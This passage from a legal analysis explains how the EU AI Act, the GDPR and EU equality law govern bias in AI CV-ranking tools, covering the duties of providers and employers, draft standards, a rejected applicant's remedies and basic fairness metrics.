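Article 10(2)(d) also requires the provider's data practices to cover its assumptions about what the data measure. A ranker trained on past decisions uses "got an interview" as a sign of "suited to the job". If a recruiter rejected a good applicant out of prejudice, the record of that rejection is accurate but a poor measure of her ability. A firm that checked its data only for typing errors and missing fields would miss this problem.

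### Representative data and local conditions

Article 10(3) requires data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people the provider intends the system to be used on. The Act doesn't specify whether the data should represent past applicants, qualified people or the whole labour market.

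If 900 of a firm's 1,000 past applicants for warehouse jobs were men, a data set with the same proportions reflects the applicants accurately but contains only 100 women. If one applicant in ten got an interview, the firm would have about ten successful women to learn from. Adding more women would make the results for women more reliable, but the data would be less like the real applicant pool. Article 10(3) allows a combination of data sets to meet the requirements, so the firm could keep one realistic set and one balanced set.

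Under Article 10(4), the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A ranker developed on American CVs may score a German apprenticeship wrongly. A bias test that uses names typical of Black and White Americans would reveal little about how the tool treats applicants with Turkish names in Germany. A firm that sells the same tool in ten countries will probably need some test data from each of them.

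### Does Article 10 cover the system's output?

Legal scholars disagree about whether Article 10 concerns only data or also what the system does with it. Those who read it narrowly point to its title, "Data and data governance", and to the opening words of paragraph 2, which subject *data sets* to certain practices. On this reading, a firm complies with the article by examining and correcting its data, even if it never compares the scores its system gives different groups.

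The broad reading starts from the purpose of the examination. A provider can hardly tell whether a bias is likely to lead to discrimination without looking at the system's results. Testing data exist to evaluate a finished system. The Act's permission to use sensitive data also refers to bias detection "in relation to high-risk AI systems", not data sets. Recital 9 of the AI Omnibus likewise describes a duty to establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases, without limiting it to biases in data.

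Research on language models supports the broad reading. Karvonen and Marks produced racial and gender gaps in interview rates by adding ordinary details about an employer to the prompt. The training data stayed the same, so a firm that examined only its data would miss such an effect.

Other articles require the provider to test the system itself, however this dispute is resolved. The dispute could still affect the use of sensitive data, because the permission Article 4a(1) gives providers of high-risk systems depends on the duties in Article 10(2)(f) and (g). If those duties covered only data, a provider would have a weaker legal basis for using applicants' ethnic origin to check the ranker's scores.

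### Risk management and testing

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the product. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are and take measures against them. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For example, the provider may tell recruiters to treat scores only as a guide, but it can foresee that a recruiter with 400 applications will ignore everyone who scores below 70.

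Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The provider is therefore responsible for a screen that hides the CVs of low-scoring applicants, but not for a store manager's own prejudice. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This could matter to a supermarket chain that hires sixteen-year-olds for weekend work.

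The provider must test the system before it goes on sale, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose (Article 9(8)). The provider therefore has to decide in advance what to measure and which results are acceptable. Otherwise it could calculate several measures of bias and report only the one on which the system did best. This requirement does not stop the provider from setting a lenient threshold.

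Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken its measures, if that risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment, but in practice it will be the provider, at least until an authority investigates.

### Feedback loops

A ranker can create evidence that seems to confirm its own scores. Suppose it places twenty of 200 applicants at the top of the list, and recruiters interview only those twenty, so nobody from the other 180 can be hired. If the firm later retrains the model with hired applicants as successes and everyone else as failures, all 180 will count as failures, and the new version will learn to rank similar applicants low. A small disadvantage for one group can persist or grow in this way, even if its low-ranked members would have done the job well.

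Under Article 15(4), the provider of a system that continues to learn after sale must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible. Article 10(2)(f) also requires an examination for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That wording fits a model that is retrained every three months and delivered as updates well, so its provider would gain little by arguing that Article 15(4) doesn't apply because the system doesn't learn between updates.

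One remedy is to have recruiters also interview a few applicants chosen at random from further down the list, so that the firm learns whether its low scores were justified. But this takes up recruiters' time, and only the employer can arrange it.

### What the provider must tell its customers

The firm must give the supermarket chain instructions for use that state the tool's accuracy, its limitations and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk. Under Article 13(3)(b)(v), the instructions must also describe, "when appropriate", how the tool performs for specific persons or groups.

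A firm would struggle to justify using the words "when appropriate" to leave out an embarrassing result for a hiring tool, since discrimination is one of the main reasons for classifying such tools as high-risk. The duty to disclose circumstances that may lead to risks has no such qualification. If testing shows that the ranker regularly underrates older applicants, Article 13 requires the firm to tell the chain, but not the applicants.

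The provider must prepare technical documentation before the first sale. Under Annex IV, this must describe the testing procedures and data and the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and include dated and signed test reports. This is strong evidence that the provider must examine the system's outputs, however Article 10 is read, because a data set affects people only through those outputs.

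The provider must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years, but it need only keep the system's automatic logs for six months, unless another law requires longer. If an authority investigates a complaint two years after a rejection, the provider should still have its test reports but may no longer have a record of how the system treated that applicant.

### Monitoring after the sale

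Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can check whether the system still complies. The provider may not have the information it needs to check for bias. If it hosts the ranker on its own servers, it can see the scores but not necessarily who got the job, and it will rarely know the applicants' ethnic origin. Some of the data must come from employers, who may not want to share them.

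If the firm has reason to believe that the ranker does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate (Article 20). A discriminatory fault could also be a "serious incident", which the firm must report to the authorities, because the definition includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. The definition leaves open whether a court or equality body must establish the breach first, and a firm that fears liability may prefer to wait until one does.

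The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. It can no longer impose a standard plan.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act requires metrics and thresholds, but it doesn't specify a fairness metric or set a limit on the difference between groups. It also doesn't list the groups that a provider must test. Its reference to discrimination prohibited by EU law points to the characteristics in the equality directives, and its reference to fundamental rights to the longer list in Article 21 of the EU Charter, which also includes language, social origin and property.

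Articles 9 and 10 refer to examination, measures and testing, but don't use the word "audit" for this duty. A commercial "AI Act bias audit" may help with compliance, but the Act doesn't require one for hiring tools.

There are good reasons for this flexibility. The same rules apply to hiring, credit scoring and border control, and a single threshold would suit few of these uses. Common measures of fairness can also conflict, so a law that required all of them would sometimes be impossible to comply with. But two firms with identical rankers could choose different metrics, groups and thresholds, and both conclude that they comply.

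### When the tool runs on another company's model

A firm can also build a ranker without training a model. It writes a prompt that describes the job, sends it with each CV to another company's language model, and asks for a score. The firm is still the provider of the hiring tool, but it has never seen the text the model was trained on.

Two paragraphs of Article 10 could then apply. Article 10(1) covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data", and applies the quality rules to training, validation and testing data. Article 10(6) covers systems developed without such techniques, and applies the rules only to testing data.

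The case for Article 10(1) is that a language model is the product of training, whoever carried it out. The model's biases also come largely from that training, so a rule that ignored it would leave out a likely cause of unfair scores. The case for Article 10(6) is that it refers to the *development* of the system, and the firm developed its tool by writing instructions. The firm also cannot examine or correct the model company's data. A duty that no such firm could fulfil would in effect ban these tools, and the legislators could have banned them openly if they had wanted to.

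The second reading is more practical, but the choice may matter little. Article 10(1) applies the quality rules "whenever such data sets are used", and a firm that only writes prompts can say that it used only a testing data set. The two paragraphs then lead to the same result, unless an authority decides that the firm also "used" the model company's training data by building on the model.

Either way, the firm's test CVs must be representative of the applicants and suited to the country and the job. If the firm adjusts the prompt until the results on those CVs look fair, it needs a fresh set for the final check, because testing data must provide an independent evaluation.

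If the firm fine-tunes the model on its own hiring data, it has trained a model, and Article 10(1) applies at least to those data. It is less clear whether Article 10(1) covers sample CVs in the prompt. They can influence the scores much as training examples would, but the Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's "learnable parameters", and a prompt doesn't change those. The firm would still have to test their effect under Article 9.

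### The written agreement with the model company

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between a provider and its suppliers must also cover technical access. The AI Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, which made clear that companies selling access to language models are included. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A firm that downloads an open general-purpose model therefore still needs an agreement with the company that released it, and the Act doesn't specify how to make one when their only contact is a download page.

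For a CV ranker, a useful agreement would give the firm access to a fixed version of the model and notice before the supplier replaces it. Otherwise, the supplier could change the model without warning, and the firm's test results would apply only to the old version. The firm would also need permission to run tens of thousands of test CVs and access to any results the supplier has on how the model treats different groups.

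The Act doesn't prescribe any of these contract terms. A small software firm has little power to negotiate with a large AI company and will often have to accept its standard contract. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms.

Providers of general-purpose models must already give firms that build on them some documentation, including the type and origin of the training data (Annex XII). The AI Office can request the fuller documentation in Annex XI, which also covers methods for detecting identifiable biases. The AI Office can therefore learn more about a model's bias than the firm responsible for the hiring tool, unless the agreement under Article 25(4) supplies the missing information.

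### Who checks the maker's work?

Before the ranker goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(2), the provider of a hiring tool carries this out itself, without an outside assessor. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking, and registers the system.

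A harmonised standard would make the result of the checking easier to defend, though it would not change who does it. Following a published standard gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, as the European Commission explained in its request for the standards, but only as far as the standard covers them. An authority that doubted the ranker would then have to explain why following the standard was not enough. The presumption doesn't extend to equality law.

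Publication here means that a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act. That review took about three months for the standard on quality management. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that the reference appeared on 14 October.

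The table shows the four standards most relevant to bias. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to national standards bodies in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft open for comment since October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | In development |

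EN 18286 requires a provider to organise its work properly but doesn't define an acceptable level of bias. The draft on data sets is more relevant to bias. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the draft defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which closely match the criteria in Article 10(3). The draft could therefore help the firm decide how many women its warehouse data should contain.

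### The draft standard on bias

prEN 18283 is the draft that affects hiring tools most directly. According to DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias that results from the design of the algorithm. The draft therefore reflects the broad reading of the provider's duties.

Napolitano (2026) describes the draft in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the Charter. For each risk it chooses a metric, justifies the choice and sets an error tolerance before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation. The draft includes the caveat that a system cannot optimise every metric at once.

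Under the draft, the provider has to show that the system is acceptable rather than presume it is. This could make a large difference when a test is small. Suppose the ranker selects 10 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men. The sample shows no gap, but with so few people the true gap could plausibly be as large as 16 percentage points in either direction. The firm would pass if it only had to avoid a statistically significant gap. To show that the gap was below five points, it would need about 500 people in each group, even if the selection rates were again identical. Requiring firms to show this removes the incentive to test as few people as possible.

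The draft is weaker on what happens after the ranker produces its scores. According to Napolitano, the provider must test the data and the system's output, but tests of real-world outcomes are only recommended. This may be because the employer holds the information about who got the job. But recruiters can add their own bias to neutral advice, as the German and Italian professionals did in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, and tests of the scores alone wouldn't reveal it.

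The draft also leaves the decision about fairness mostly to the provider. According to DIN's summary, the scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", based on their own specification of the system. On its own, this would be a poor definition of bias for hiring, since an employer that wants candidates with uninterrupted careers may not regard the resulting disadvantage for women as unwanted. The required list of groups partly corrects this, because the provider must at least consider sex and explain its choice of metric.

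The draft could still change, but perhaps not before its first edition is published. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set out an exceptional procedure under which a standard can skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. The committee would then address the comments in the next version. If the standards bodies use this procedure for prEN 18283, providers may have the standard in time for December 2027, but with faults that commentators have already pointed out.

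### Should a standards committee decide what is fair?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. A non-governmental organisation complained about their AI standards work to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said that the public could not see who sat on the AI standards committee or read its minutes, and that large technology companies dominated the work. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

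*Standardised bias?*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, more broadly questions whether standardisation is a feasible and legitimate way to deal with bias, given the fundamental rights involved. How much unequal treatment a hiring tool may produce is partly a political question, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. The draft on bias largely avoids answering it by leaving metrics and tolerances to providers, but each company then decides for itself. A fixed threshold would be more consistent, but there would then be a stronger case for setting it through legislation.

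Until the standard is ready, providers can use older technical documents. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on AI bias, lists several fairness metrics in its table of contents. ISO/IEC (2024) covers ways to treat unwanted bias in systems that classify people or predict a number, including many CV rankers. Neither gives a presumption of conformity, but a provider that followed them could at least show that its methods were already published.

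The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 concern classification, though according to the website HumanXAI (2026), the Commission also asked in the consultation for suggestions for later guidelines on the requirements. Article 96 of the Act requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 but sets no deadline for them. The AI Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Those guidelines will be of limited use to the maker of a CV ranker.

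### The case for and against self-assessment

Recital 125 of the Act explains why makers assess their own hiring systems. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but not with the risks of systems such as hiring tools, so the Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Among the uses in Annex III, only certain biometric systems may need outside assessment.

Self-assessment has practical advantages. The firm knows its ranker better than a visiting assessor would, and it can test each new version during development. Hiring software changes often, and waiting for outside approval could delay bias fixes as well as new features. Without an agreed metric or threshold, an outside assessor would also have little to certify except that the firm had followed its own plan.

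The main argument against self-assessment is the conflict of interest. The firm chooses the groups, the metric and the tolerance, runs the test and judges the result, and it earns nothing if it decides not to sell the product. FRA interviewed providers and found that they often relied on unproven countermeasures, which suggests that even well-meaning firms may overestimate their own work. They may also overlook a group that an outsider would have asked about.

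Napolitano adds that applicants have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose, what biases it found or how much bias it considers acceptable. The bias profile goes only to the authorities, so discrimination won't come to light unless someone takes the initiative to look for it, as Global Witness did with Facebook's job advertisements. This is a more serious problem for CV rankers, because outsiders usually can't submit large numbers of test CVs to an employer's private system, whereas anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook.

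Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and order corrections, and fines give providers a reason to be honest. But authorities mostly use these powers after a system is sold, and they need enough staff and technical knowledge to recognise a badly chosen test.

Publishing a summary of the bias profile would answer part of the objection and cost less than compulsory outside assessment. Employers could compare products, and researchers could see which groups a firm had left out of its tests. A list of tested groups, metrics and results reveals little about how a ranker works, though providers would object that rivals might learn trade secrets. The Act doesn't prevent a firm from publishing such a summary, and a large employer could make it a condition of purchase.

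The Commission could also introduce outside assessment of hiring tools later. Article 43(6) allows it to do so by delegated act, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough qualified assessors exist. There are currently no assessors for hiring tools, because the codes used to designate assessors for Annex III systems cover only biometrics, according to recital 43 of the AI Omnibus. The Commission would therefore also have to add a code for recruitment before an outside body could assess a CV ranker.

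## What must the employer do, and how can a rejected candidate challenge the result?

The provider's self-assessment covers the ranker as delivered. The ranker's effect on applicants also depends on the employer, which chooses the settings, supplies the job description and decides how closely to follow the scores. Article 26 of the Act sets the main duties for employers and other deployers of high-risk systems. These duties mostly concern how deployers use the systems.

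### What Article 26 requires

The supermarket chain must follow the provider's instructions for using the ranker. If the instructions limit the tool to CVs in German, the chain may not run it on CVs in Polish. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A well-trained recruiter still lacks authority if she needs a manager's permission to interview anyone who scores below 70. Support presumably includes enough time to read the CVs, although the Act sets no minimum.

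Article 26(4) requires the employer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. This requirement is hard to apply to a single CV, which represents one person. It makes more sense if the chain gives the ranker examples to compare applicants with, such as the CVs of its twenty best store managers. If eighteen of those managers are men, the chain has created a problem that the provider's tests could not have found.

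The chain must monitor the ranker as the instructions describe, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the ranker as instructed may put fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

Before using the system at the workplace, employers must also inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. This clearly covers employees who apply for promotion through the ranker. It is less clear whether employers must tell a works council about a tool that ranks only outside applicants, though Article 2(11) allows national law and collective agreements to require more.

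A separate rule, Article 26(11), covers outside applicants. It requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. It doesn't require the employer to disclose a score or explain how to object, so one sentence in the application form might be enough to comply.

### No express duty to test for bias

None of these duties expressly requires an employer to run a bias test. In recital 9 of the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators wrote that harmful biases could also result from the actions of deployers. They responded with Article 4a(2), which lets deployers use sensitive data for bias testing under strict conditions but, according to its last sentence, "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

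A duty can still arise indirectly, through the provider's instructions. If they include comparing the selection rates of men and women every three months, Article 26 requires the chain to do so. The provider needs the results for its own monitoring and often can't see who got an interview, so it has a reason to ask for the comparison. But it also has a commercial reason to keep the instructions short.

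Equality law gives the employer a stronger reason to test. The chain is responsible for its own hiring decisions even if another company's software put women at a disadvantage, and indirect discrimination requires no intent. Once a claimant raises a presumption of discrimination, the chain must disprove it, and it will have little evidence if it has never compared its results. Meta lost its Dutch case partly because it could not show that it monitored its algorithm.

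Not testing the tool for bias would be a poor strategy for the chain, although a cautious lawyer might advise it. A chain that finds a gap after 300 applications can correct it before it affects 3,000 people, and not knowing about indirect discrimination is no defence. The lawyer's concern would be that a bad test result could help a claimant and could oblige the chain to suspend the tool and report it. This is a weakness in the Act, because an employer that avoids testing also avoids the knowledge that triggers its duties.

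### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights?

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. For recruitment tools, the duty covers bodies governed by public law and private companies that provide public services. A city council must therefore assess a CV ranker, and a company that runs a public hospital probably must too. The supermarket chain and most other private employers need not, because they don't provide public services. Article 27 also covers deployers of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, but on its natural reading a bank must assess only its credit-scoring system, not its hiring software.

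The assessment must describe how, when and how often the council will use the ranker, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also set out arrangements for human oversight and handling complaints. The council sends the results to the market surveillance authority. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider. It must update the assessment if circumstances change.

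Excluding private employers from the Article 27 assessment is hard to justify by the harm to applicants. A council that hires thirty people a year must do the assessment, while a chain that screens 50,000 applicants need not. One defence is that the chain will usually need a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, which also considers risks to people's rights. Article 26(9) requires employers to use the provider's information for that assessment. Because the two assessments overlap, the AI Omnibus lets deployers that must do both refer from one to the other. But an employer ordinarily keeps its data protection assessment to itself, whereas the authority receives every Article 27 assessment.

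### How an employer becomes a provider

An employer can unintentionally take on all the provider's duties, including those on bias. Article 25(1) lists three ways this can happen, and the simplest is rebranding. If the chain puts its own name on the ranker, it becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. However, the rebranding rule allows a contract to leave the provider's duties with the software firm.

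The second way is a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Suppose the firm's assessment covers a setting that lets customers give more weight to experience. The chain may use that setting freely. But if the chain retrains the ranker on its own hiring records, the firm's bias tests no longer apply to the tool, and the chain has probably become the provider.

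The third is repurposing, which covers only systems that were not already high-risk, such as a contract-summarising tool that an employer reconfigures to rank applicants. If the chain adapted the CV ranker to choose employees for redundancy, this rule would not apply, because the ranker is already high-risk. But the change of purpose would count as a substantial modification, so the result would be the same.

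In each case, the chain must normally complete a conformity assessment and prepare technical documentation before it uses the system. The software firm is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must usually help the chain. The amended Article 99, in the marked-up text published by Osborne Clarke, allows authorities to fine a firm that refuses.

### What a rejected candidate can ask for under the AI Act

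Suppose Ines applies in 2028 to manage one of the chain's stores. She has ten years' experience and took two years off to look after her children. The ranker places her 214th out of 400, the recruiters interview the top twenty, and Ines receives a standard rejection.

Her rights under the AI Act depend first on the age of the software. If the lenient rule for older systems covers the ranker, the chain has no duty under the Act to tell her about the ranker or explain the result. Her rights under the GDPR and equality law apply either way.

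If the ranker is newer, Ines can ask the chain for an explanation under Article 86. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision significantly affects someone, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The chain must clearly explain the ranker's role and the main elements of the decision. The right still applies when a recruiter makes the final choice using the software's ranking, which is a common arrangement.

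Article 86 does not entitle Ines to a new decision, an interview or information about other applicants, and it sets no deadline for the chain's answer. The chain could dispute that it decided "on the basis of" the score, for instance by saying that its recruiters read all 400 CVs. Because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, the chain may also refer her to the GDPR. Ines would do best to invoke both laws in one letter, since she can't know how the chain made its decision.

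She may also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 if she has grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. Organisations can complain too, so a trade union could collect similar cases. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the article doesn't oblige it to decide whether the chain treated Ines unlawfully, and she cannot get compensation this way. Data protection law offers more, because the Court of Justice has held that a data protection authority's decision on a complaint is subject to full review by a court.

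### When a score counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Employers usually reply that a recruiter makes the decision. A German credit company tried a similar argument in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. (CJEU stands for Court of Justice of the European Union.)

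SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe the person no explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one. The Court also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

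How far this helps Ines depends on what the chain's recruiters do with the scores. The constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judgment rests on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If the recruiters only interview the top twenty, the ranker seems to play much the same role as the score in that judgment. If they regularly pick people from further down, her case is weaker. The Court gave no percentage at which heavy reliance begins.

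Unlike in the SCHUFA case, a software firm often scores applicants on the employer's behalf, so the employer is responsible for both the score and the rejection, and the gap that concerned the Court doesn't arise. The chain could argue that a court should therefore look at the whole process, including the recruiter. But it would be strange if an employer could hide behind a recruiter who approves the list unread when a bank can't hide behind an outside score.

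Even a successful argument under Article 22 may not get Ines the job. The chain might persuade a court that, because it had thousands of applicants, automated screening was necessary before it could offer anyone a contract. The chain would then have to let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, but a recruiter could still reject her after following those steps properly.

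### What must an explanation contain?

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) clarified this right in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Dun & Bradstreet case. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

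The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It would help Ines challenge her rejection to learn that the ranker deducted points for her two years at home, and that she would have come fifteenth without the deduction. A page of formulas would hardly help her.

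A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must submit it to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, rather than simply withhold it, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Ines's request goes to the chain, which may first have to get the information about the CV ranker from the software firm. The chain would be wise to secure that right in the contract.

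If Article 22 doesn't apply because a recruiter really made the decision, Ines can still ask for her own personal data, including the score. But neither the score nor an explanation of it will show how the ranker treated other women. She needs figures on the whole group to see that.

### The burden of proof in a discrimination claim

In a discrimination case, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it didn't discriminate. This rule exists because the employer holds most of the evidence, but a rejected applicant may lack enough evidence even for the first step.

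The Court dealt with this problem in the case of Galina Meister, a Russian national with a Russian degree in systems engineering that Germany recognised. According to *Selection for interview*, by the British law firm Thompsons, she applied for a job as an experienced software developer in October 2006, and the company rejected her by letter a few days later. She wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else.

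According to the CJEU's press release on *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), a rejected applicant who plausibly meets the advertised requirements has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else. But an employer's refusal to give any information at all may be one of the factors that lead a court to presume discrimination.

Ines can ask how many men and women applied and how many of each got an interview, but under this ruling the chain may refuse to tell her. If it gives her no information at all, that would count in her favour, though it might not be enough on its own. The chain could weaken that argument by sending her something harmless, such as a description of its selection stages, and saying it had not refused everything.

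The explanation of her score may be more useful. If it shows that career breaks lowered her score, Ines can use public statistics on who takes career breaks to argue that the rule puts women at a disadvantage. She can then begin her case without figures from the chain, although the court must still decide whether the public statistics are good enough.

Time may be a bigger obstacle. The GDPR gives the chain one month to answer a request for data, or up to three if the request is complex. In Germany, a rejected applicant generally has two months from the rejection to claim compensation for discrimination. Ines may have to make her claim before she knows what the ranker did.

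### What equality bodies can obtain

An equality body may be able to get documents that Ines can't. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights may see the information and documentation that the AI Act requires, if they need it for their work. For a CV ranker, those documents should include the provider's bias tests. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone broke the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the ranker.

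Under the AI Omnibus, an equality body must now send its request to the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or employer. The extra step makes equality bodies depend on an authority that may have other priorities, but it could also help them, since the authority has technical powers that most equality bodies lack. According to recital 36, equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

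Under Article 77, the equality body must treat the documents as confidential, so it can't simply hand them to Ines. And it can obtain only documents that already exist. The provider must document its bias tests before the sale, but the chain has no express duty to test, so there may be no record of how many women its recruiters rejected.

### Which authority is responsible?

National market surveillance authorities supervise most providers and employers. Each member state may choose which authority oversees recruitment AI, whereas for AI in policing and migration the Act requires a data protection authority or one with similar independence. Some member states set up their authorities late, and a complaint under Article 85 is of little use where the authority isn't ready to handle it.

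Once the authorities are operating, they can demand a provider's training and testing data and, as a last resort, its source code. They can order a company to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 82, an authority can also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still puts fundamental rights at risk. This power could matter for bias, because a provider that chose a lenient threshold may have met every formal requirement.

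The Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence over some providers under the amended Article 75. It supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms, such as Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements. It also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same group. The Act makes some exceptions to this second rule, but none for recruitment.

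If a large AI company sold a CV ranker built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that company, and a national authority would supervise the supermarket chain that used the ranker. A national authority would also supervise a small firm that built its ranker on another company's model. Ines can't reasonably be expected to know which model is behind her rejection. If she complains about the provider to the wrong authority, that authority can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

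### Fines

Article 99 sets maximum fines. The percentages refer to a company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A banned practice, such as inferring applicants' emotions from their faces | €35 million or 7% |
| The provider's duties, or the employer's duties under Article 26 | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
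| The impact assessment (Article 27) or the explanation (Article 86) | None set for national authorities |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized ones. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for breaching Article 26. A software firm with a turnover of €10 million could face at most €300,000 for a badly biased ranker, even if it had sold the tool to hundreds of employers.

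The last row of the table shows a gap in Ines's protection. Member states must set penalties for every infringement, but they can choose a mild one for an employer that ignores her request under Article 86. The AI Office has wider powers and can fine the companies it supervises up to €15 million or 3% for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99 omits. It can also add daily penalties until they comply. Each member state also decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a city council that neglects its duties as an employer may face no fine.

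## How is bias in hiring measured, and how does EU equality law judge the figures?

To show that the chain discriminated, Ines needs figures for women as a group, and the software firm needs similar figures for its own bias tests. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to the chain for management jobs over a year, and the recruiters use the ranker to shortlist 180 of the men and 84 of the women. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass this stage, is 30% for men and 21% for women.

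The difference between the rates is 9 percentage points and their ratio is 0.70, so a woman was 30% less likely than a man to reach the shortlist. Neither number shows whether the ranker was unfair, because the men may have been better qualified. Other measures account for qualifications, but they require information that employers rarely have.

### Four measures and the data they need

In the table, n is the number of applicants in a group, s the number on the shortlist, q the number qualified, and t the number both qualified and on the shortlist. Subscript 1 stands for men and 2 for women. In the last row, n(r) and q(r) count only applicants with score r.

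| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | s₁/n₁ − s₂/n₂ | Each applicant's group and result |
| Selection-rate ratio | (s₂/n₂) ÷ (s₁/n₁) | The same |
| Equal opportunity | t₁/q₁ = t₂/q₂ | Also who was qualified, including among those rejected |
| Calibration | q₁(r)/n₁(r) = q₂(r)/n₂(r) for every score r | Groups, scores and who was qualified |

Equal opportunity means that qualified men and qualified women have the same chance of reaching the shortlist. Suppose the ranker shortlisted only qualified people. If 240 of the men and 112 of the women were qualified, it shortlisted 75% of the qualified people in each group and meets the standard, despite the ratio of 0.70. If 160 of the women were qualified instead, it shortlisted only 52.5% of them, and the same shortlist looks seriously biased.

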